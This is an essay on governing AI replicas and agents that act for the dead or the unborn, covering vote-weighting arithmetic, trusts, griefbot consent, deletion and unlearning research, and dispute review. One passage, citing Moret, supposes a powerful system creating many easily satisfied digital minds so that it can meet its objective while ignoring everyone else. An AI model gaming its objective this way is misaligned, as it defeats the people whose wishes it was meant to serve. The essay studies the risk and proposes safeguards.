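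Paine's argument is stronger against an AI system than it was against a constitution. Living judges interpret a constitution, and officials can neglect the parts that nobody believes in any more. An AI system that applies fixed values to millions of cases does not need their cooperation. In an Arbital thought experiment, the ancient Greeks program a superintelligence to promote glorious deaths in battle. If they had succeeded, later generations might have had no officials to persuade to ignore that goal.

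Future generations may not notice the problem. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models how a population's norms change when people use AI frequently, and warns of value lock-in when the system's values don't adapt. Someone who has taken advice from a system since childhood may share its values because they learned those values from it.

### Counting the dead and the unborn

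Some researchers have tried to represent humanity's preferences as data. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) imagine a table with a row for every person and a column for every feature the future might have. They leave open whether to delete a person's row at death, and for now they count only the living.

The choice makes a large difference. The Population Reference Bureau, an American research organisation, estimated in 2022 that about 117 billion people had ever been born. About 8 billion of them were alive, so roughly 110 billion were dead.

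Suppose a company runs an AI adviser that families around the world use, and must decide whether the adviser should tell wives to obey their husbands. Suppose also that 25% of the living and 80% of the dead would say yes. These percentages are invented, as are those for the unborn in the table.

| Who votes | Votes of the living | Votes of the absent | Share saying yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The living | 8 billion | None | 25% |
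| The living and the dead, equally | 8 billion | 110 billion | 76% |
| The dead, with a tenth of a vote each | 8 billion | 11 billion | 57% |
| The dead, with votes that halve every 100 years | 8 billion | 7.2 billion | 51% |
| The dead, with votes that halve every 30 years | 8 billion | 2.2 billion | 37% |
| The next century's births, if the adviser says yes | 8 billion | 13 billion | 59% |
| The next century's births, if the adviser says no | 8 billion | 13 billion | 16% |

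With equal votes, the dead decide. Even if every living person voted no, 75% of the votes would still be for yes.

Discounting the votes of the dead reduces their power, but somebody has to choose the rate. If 50 million people died every year and each vote halved every T years, the votes of the dead would add up to 50 million × T/0.693. A half-life of 100 years gives the dead 7.2 billion votes and a narrow yes, while a half-life of 30 years gives them 2.2 billion and a clear no, so the company could get either answer by choosing the rate. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), which proposes a way to update a system's values as people change, acknowledges that its choice of jury, questions and voting rule similarly affects whose values count.

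Counting the unborn creates a different problem. About 130 million babies are born each year, or 13 billion in a century at that rate. Suppose people grow up believing the adviser's answer, so that 80% of them say yes if its answer is yes and 10% say yes if its answer is no. Then 59% of all voters agree with the adviser if its answer is yes, and 84% agree with it if its answer is no. The company can give either answer and say that the majority agrees.

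A more powerful system could do this deliberately. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret considers a system that must satisfy everyone who will exist after it acts. It could create vast numbers of digital minds with very simple wishes, satisfy them, and ignore everyone else. Moret would count new beings only once they exist, and let those already included decide which beings the system creates. This removes the system's incentive to create beings because they are easy to satisfy, but the first generation still shapes the next one.

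Giving representatives of the dead and the unborn a veto, but only over steps that nobody can reverse, would avoid the head count. Because a later generation could retrain the adviser, the living would decide what it says, and they would choose no. If the company wanted to make a yes or a no permanent, either representative could block it. Yudkowsky similarly recommends that the system need much better evidence to act on the wishes of people's distant future selves than to heed their warnings. Limiting the veto also limits what its holder can demand in return for not using it. But people will disagree about which steps are irreversible, and delay can also do permanent damage.

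Reserved seats give absent people a small, fixed share of the vote, so creating more people would not win more seats. In an assembly of 100 with 80 seats for the living and 10 each for the dead and the unborn, the adviser's yes would get between 29 and 36 votes, depending on which future the unborn come from. The 20 reserved seats could change the result only if the living were split more evenly than 50 to 30.

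Living people would have to fill those seats. *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?* (Byskov and Hyams, 2022) argues that representatives of future generations should meet criteria that those generations could hypothetically accept. Such criteria might exclude the company's employees, but the remaining candidates still would not know what people in 2090 will think about marriage. Someone with a limited veto would have less to guess, because they would only need to know that later people may want to change the answer. For the adviser, the company should let the living decide, use dead people's reasons as evidence, and give someone independent the power to block a permanent answer.

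### A founder who goes on deciding

The case for following a dead person's wishes is stronger when the money was theirs. Suppose Victor, who founded a shipping company, leaves 60% of its shares to a trust. He also leaves an AI agent, trained on forty years of his letters and decisions, and asks that it vote the shares, make charitable grants and advise his children.

A surrogate cannot cast someone's ballot in an election, but shares are property, and their owner can usually appoint someone else to vote them. Here the trustees own the shares. Victor can bind the trustees through the terms of the trust, but the agent cannot bind them on its own, and they remain responsible for how they use the shares.

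In 2045 the company needs new ships. Victor always opposed electric ships because the batteries of his day were too heavy, so the agent recommends diesel. This is like giving Fred box A, because Victor wanted reliable ships and had no attachment to diesel itself. The agent could be designed to correct for new facts, but each correction makes its decisions less clearly Victor's. Yudkowsky thinks people should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, and Victor can no longer say that he has heard the argument and still disagrees.

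Victor might have changed his values as well as his beliefs about batteries. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that a system aligned to a snapshot of someone's preferences may misrepresent that person's longer-term commitments. A living founder who meets his first employees' grandchildren may come to care more about their jobs than about profit, but an agent frozen at his death cannot have that experience. The trustees should treat the agent's recommendation as evidence of what Victor thought and vote according to their duties to the beneficiaries.

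People can use charitable trusts to direct how their money is spent for centuries after they die. In England a charity can last forever, but a court or the Charity Commission can change its purposes if they become impossible to carry out or stop being a suitable and effective use of the money. The court or Commission must consider the spirit of the original gift as well as present social and economic conditions. Lawyers call this power *cy-près*, from old French words meaning "as near as possible".

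Courts do not change the terms of a charitable gift just because the money could do more good elsewhere. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left oil shares for the benefit of Marin County, one of the richest counties in California. The shares turned out to be worth many times what anyone had expected, and the foundation in charge asked to spend some of the money in poorer places nearby, but a court refused in 1986. The law can, however, override a donor's values. Stephen Girard, who died in 1831, left money for a school in Philadelphia for poor white orphan boys. After years of litigation over racial discrimination, the school admitted its first Black pupils in 1968.

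Victor's agent would be harder for a court to correct. Girard's condition was written in his will, where lawyers could read and challenge it. If the agent had learned the same prejudice from Victor's letters, it might never state that prejudice, and rejected applicants would see only that people like them rarely received grants. Victor should therefore write down the charity's purpose, and the trustees should use the agent only to suggest grants that fit it. If a court later changed the purpose, the trustees would have to follow the new one, even if the agent kept recommending grants that fit the old one.

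The agent needs no authority to advise the children, because they can ignore its advice. The advice is most useful if the agent shows them what Victor wrote and when. They can then see that he formed his opinion of electric ships in 2024 and decide whether his reasons still hold.

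## Keeping a permission open to challenge and withdrawal

Victor's trustees can stop following his agent whenever they think it is wrong. A family that has agreed to a replica may find it harder to reverse that decision, and the replica may change before they try. Project December lost access to OpenAI's model and later returned with its own technology, so a returning user was talking to a different system. The parents of Joaquin Oliver, a student who died in the 2018 Parkland school shooting, made a replica of him that they first used privately, to hear his voice again. Spitale and Germani report that in 2025 the journalist Jim Acosta interviewed it publicly as part of the parents' campaign for gun control. Someone who would accept the first use might object to the second. Control can also pass to an heir who wants to use the replica differently, and the company that runs it can close or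 change owners.

### What an outsider can find out

A brother who dislikes his sister's replica of their father usually has no account with the company, so he depends on its public pages. Shi and DiFranzo audited those pages for 93 systems. Of these, 53 were systems whose public material described creating, preserving or simulating a dead person, and 17 did the same for dead pets. The other 23 were services that copy living people, or general voice or image tools whose makers advertised a memorial or similar use. The audit left out ordinary funeral pages and products known only from the news.

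One person coded all the systems, calling information "thin" if it was missing, ambiguous or too generic to show how a process worked. Information about consent or authority was thin in 82 systems, about objections or redress in 82, and about deletion or export in 77. To verify the represented person's identity or participation, 53 systems relied on the uploader's word. Only 11 described a clear procedure for impersonation or takedown, while 52 had a general report form, 12 gave just an email address, and 18 showed no way to object.

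The 82 systems that were thin on consent or authority include all 24 static memorial sites, which display photographs and text but don't talk. Without those sites, the figure is 58 out of 69, which is nearly as bad. Leaving out the 20 systems the coder was unsure about also barely changes the result. But nobody checked whether a second coder would have agreed, and the searches were mainly in English. The audit also can't show whether a company has good procedures behind its login page, whether deletion works when someone requests it, or whether replicas help or harm the people who use them.

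Shi and DiFranzo explain the problem with the idea of "relational authority", which means that authority over a replica is spread among people, records, companies and audiences, and shifts as these change. Pets are a clear example because a dog can't consent to anything. If a couple shared a dog and one of them has a company send messages in the dog's voice, the other may find this unbearable. None of the 17 pet systems had a stated way to settle such a disagreement.

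Their remedy gives each affected person standing to object, but not a veto. The company would have to accept an objection, preserve the disputed material, say whose authority the replica rests on and explain its decision. Spitale and Germani go further and ask for permission from every party implicated. Requiring a person's permission to use their own messages is reasonable, but requiring everyone's permission for the replica to exist would give every relative a veto, which is a bad idea here, as it was for a family's genome.

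### Consent from the person who has to listen

*Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024) distinguishes three roles. The data donor is the person whose data goes into the replica, the data recipient holds that data after the donor's death, and the service interactant is the person meant to talk to the replica. The father is a donor, and his daughter is both a recipient and an interactant. A living donor can also become an interactant, as Ruth did unwillingly when Daniel switched on her replica in front of her.

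Their principle of mutual consent requires agreement from both the donor and the interactant. They apply it less strictly to the donor because they think companies would struggle to verify a dead person's consent. Companies would instead ask the recipient questions, such as whether the person ever said how they would like to be remembered. A daughter who badly wants a chatbot can click through such questions in a minute, so in practice this part of the principle may again depend on the uploader's word.

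The interactant's part is stronger. In one invented scenario, a dying man, Henry, secretly makes a replica of himself for his grandchildren and his adult children, Rebecca and Simon, and pays in advance for twenty years of service. Simon ignores the invitation to use it and gets a stream of reminders, some written by the replica. Rebecca finds the replica comforting at first and then exhausting. When she asks the company to switch it off, the company refuses because its contract was with Henry.

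Henry could consent to the use of his own voice and stories, but he could not consent on Simon's behalf to hearing from the replica. If Simon refuses, all contact with him should end immediately, without his having to give a reason. His refusal alone doesn't require the company to delete the replica while Rebecca still wants it. The company can't respect Simon's choice by having the replica ask whether he would like to talk. Henry should have asked Simon while he was alive, or a person could have written to Simon after Henry's death.

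If Rebecca wants to stop as well, Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska would let her opt out and would retire the replica after a period of inactivity. They leave the length of that period open but mention Google's policy of deleting accounts after at least two years without use. They would also restrict replicas to adults. In Henry's case, the age limit conflicts with retiring inactive replicas. A five-year-old grandchild would have to wait thirteen years to meet the replica, and a two-year rule would have deleted it long before then. The company should store it switched off until the grandchildren are old enough to choose, using the money Henry has already paid. If he had not meant the replica for them, deleting it after a few years without use would be sensible, since a stored replica can leak or pass to a new owner.

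### What a company can delete

In another of their scenarios, a woman can close her account but can't get rid of her grandmother's replica. "Delete" can mean several things, some much harder to do than others.

Source files are the easiest to remove, but a replica with long-term memory also writes its own summaries. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) tested whether secrets could be recovered after the messages containing them were deleted. With the largest model they tried, an attacker who had all the stored files could still recover 70 of 71 secrets. They then encrypted each summary with a key that depended on every message the model had seen when writing it. Destroying a message's key made every summary that depended on it unreadable, and the attacker recovered none of the secrets.

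This method also deletes memories of messages that nobody withdrew. If someone withdraws a random fraction p of the messages, a summary written from f messages survives with a probability of about (1 − p)^f. When p is 1%, a summary of 100 messages has a 37% chance of surviving, while a summary of four has a 96% chance. A company that expects withdrawals should therefore have its system summarise only a few messages at a time.

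Other messages may also imply what the deleted one said. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) put 456 secrets into long conversations, along with ordinary messages that implied each secret without stating it. After they deleted the message that stated the secret, a model given the remaining messages that implied it could still work it out 85% to 99% of the time. They designed those messages to make this possible, so the figures don't measure how often it would happen in a real family, but they do show that a replica's failure to answer a question is poor evidence that the information is gone.

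Withdrawal is fairly easy to handle when a fine-tuned model belongs to one family. The company can delete the model and its backups. If only one relative withdraws material, the company can fine-tune a fresh copy of the general model on what remains, which is inexpensive because one family's archive is small. But neither approach works if the company has also used the family's conversations to improve a model that all its customers share.

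Machine unlearning is meant to remove one person's data from a shared model. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the term should apply only when the result is practically indistinguishable from a model retrained without the data. Many methods that researchers call unlearning only teach the model to refuse or to answer differently, so the information can come back when someone rephrases the question or trains the model a little more.

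Exact removal is possible if the developer prepares for it. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a method in which the developer logs the order and settings of a further round of training. To remove some of the records, the developer returns to a copy of the model saved before it was trained on any of them, then repeats the rest of the round without them. In models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the result matched a separate reference run bit for bit. The method can't help if the developer kept no such log, and it may save little work. If 99 letters are scattered at random through the training, the first will appear, on average, 1% of the way through, and the developer must repeat everything after that point.

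Methods that need less computing than retraining from scratch have other drawbacks. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh A.P., November 2026) tested whether eleven of them made the model forget the data, preserved its other knowledge, hid from outsiders which data had been removed, and gave the company evidence to show the person who requested the removal. None did all four. The paper proposes an addition that made all eleven meet the last two criteria, but the models still retained less of their other knowledge than one retrained from scratch. The addition also uses the original model to draft every answer and discards drafts that reveal too much, so the company has to keep the model that learned the data. This may be enough for someone who wants a secret kept, but not for someone who wants their data removed completely.

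*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research up to 25 August 2026 and found too little evidence that removal lasts across a whole system, including its memory, its copies and later updates. A company can therefore honestly promise to delete files and a family's own model, but not to take one person out of a general model unless it is prepared to retrain. A proxy who wants to be able to withdraw should keep the records out of any shared model.

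### A permission record for three siblings

Shi and DiFranzo want each replica to have a record that affected people can read, showing who authorised it and on what basis. A fuller record would also settle questions the family is likely to argue about later. Suppose Helen, a widow, died last spring. Her daughter Kate wants a replica of her, her son Owen likes the idea, and her younger daughter Beth hates it. Kate fills in this record and gives copies to the company, Owen and Beth.

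| Point | Kate's entry |
|---|---|
| Proxy and source of authority | Kate, as executor. Helen's will also left her the copyright in everything Helen wrote. |
| Evidence of wishes | A text from Helen to Kate, sent after she tried a friend's replica: "I'd do that for you three, but not for strangers." |
| Act permitted | One replica that uses Helen's voice and may say new things. The company may not train any other model. |
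| Sources | Helen's voicemails and her messages to Kate and Owen. Nothing to or from Beth. |
| Audience | Kate and Owen, and Beth only if she asks. |
| Money | Kate pays $20 a month. Nobody in the family earns anything, and the replica carries no advertising. |
| Expiry | Three years, unless Kate renews after consulting Owen and Beth. |
| Who may object | All three children, and anyone whose private life appears in the sources. |
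| What ends it | Expiry, the sale or closure of the company, a new underlying model that Kate has not tested and approved, or a reviewer's decision. The company then returns the files and deletes the model. |

Eight months later, Owen lets the hospice that cared for Helen post a clip of the replica thanking its donors. Beth sees it, then learns that the replica has told Owen about her gambling debts, which she had confided to her mother. Kate had followed the record, but Helen had mentioned the debts in a message to Kate. Beth wants the replica gone, Owen wants the clip to stay up because Helen loved the hospice, and Kate wants to keep talking to the replica in private.

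Beth sends her objection to the company in writing, and the company forwards it to Kate and Owen. She doesn't need an account or a lawyer. The company pauses the replica the same day and asks the hospice to take down the clip. It keeps the model and the conversation logs for now, because deleting them would destroy the evidence of what the replica said, and Kate would lose the replica before anyone had heard her side. The pause should end after thirty days unless the reviewer extends it, and Beth should not get a second one for the same complaint. Otherwise she could keep the replica off for good by complaining every month.

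The reviewer hears the three siblings separately. The clip is easy to decide, because Helen had ruled out strangers and the hospice's donors are strangers. The debts are not much harder, because Kate's copyright gives her no more right to Beth's secrets than the father's children had to Nora's.

It is harder to decide whether to end the replica altogether. Beth argues that "you three" meant something for all of them to share, and that Helen would have hated it to divide them. She may be right, since many mothers would care more about their children getting on than about being heard after their death. Kate answers that the text shows whom the replica was for and doesn't require everyone to want it. The reviewer could reasonably side with Kate, as long as Beth never has to encounter the replica. Without the text, Kate would have only her own wish to set against Beth's objection, and the replica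 should end.

The hospice removes the clip, and Owen may no longer share the replica with anyone. The company deletes the fine-tuned model. It removes Helen's messages about the debts, and also those about the car Beth sold to pay them, since they could reveal the secret. It then trains a new model, and somebody Beth trusts questions the model before Kate gets it back. The reviewer gives written reasons, and any of the three can appeal. Owen will still remember what he heard, and some of the hospice's followers may have saved the clip.

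### Who should review the dispute

Spitale and Germani would let the heirs or executors revise, pause or retire a replica, and would make the company a custodian with duties to them like a fiduciary's. This works well when a family agrees, but in Helen's family it would make Kate, as executor, the judge of a complaint about her own replica. The table compares four alternatives, including an independent data trustee, who would hold the files and control access to the replica on the family's behalf.

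| Reviewer | Independence | Cost | Knowledge of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | High | High, and often slow | Whatever the parties can prove |
| Ethics committee | Good, if the company does not appoint it | Moderate | Little, though members may be used to family disagreements |
| Independent data trustee | Good, if the company can neither pay nor dismiss the trustee | Moderate, if many families share it | Potentially good, if the person chose and met the trustee |
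| Platform | Poor, because it earns money while the replica runs | Low for the family | Holds the records but never knew the person |

The platform has to carry out the pause because nobody else can act within hours. It should not make the final decision, since it would lose Kate's $20 a month if Beth won. A hospital-style ethics committee would be a fairer judge, but such committees mostly advise, so the company could ignore one unless its contract made the advice binding.

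A court can give orders to Owen, the hospice and the company. But few people would pay for a lawsuit over a private chatbot, and Beth may have no legal right that the replica infringes. The record would help her here if the company's contract let everyone named in it enforce its terms.

The data trustee looks like the best choice for most families, with a court available to hear appeals and deal with companies that ignore a decision. Hardly anyone offers this service yet, and it would need funding. A trustee paid by the company for each case would have a reason to favor the company, so customers could instead pay a small sum into a separate fund when they sign up. Helen could have chosen the trustee herself and spent an hour explaining what she meant by "you three".
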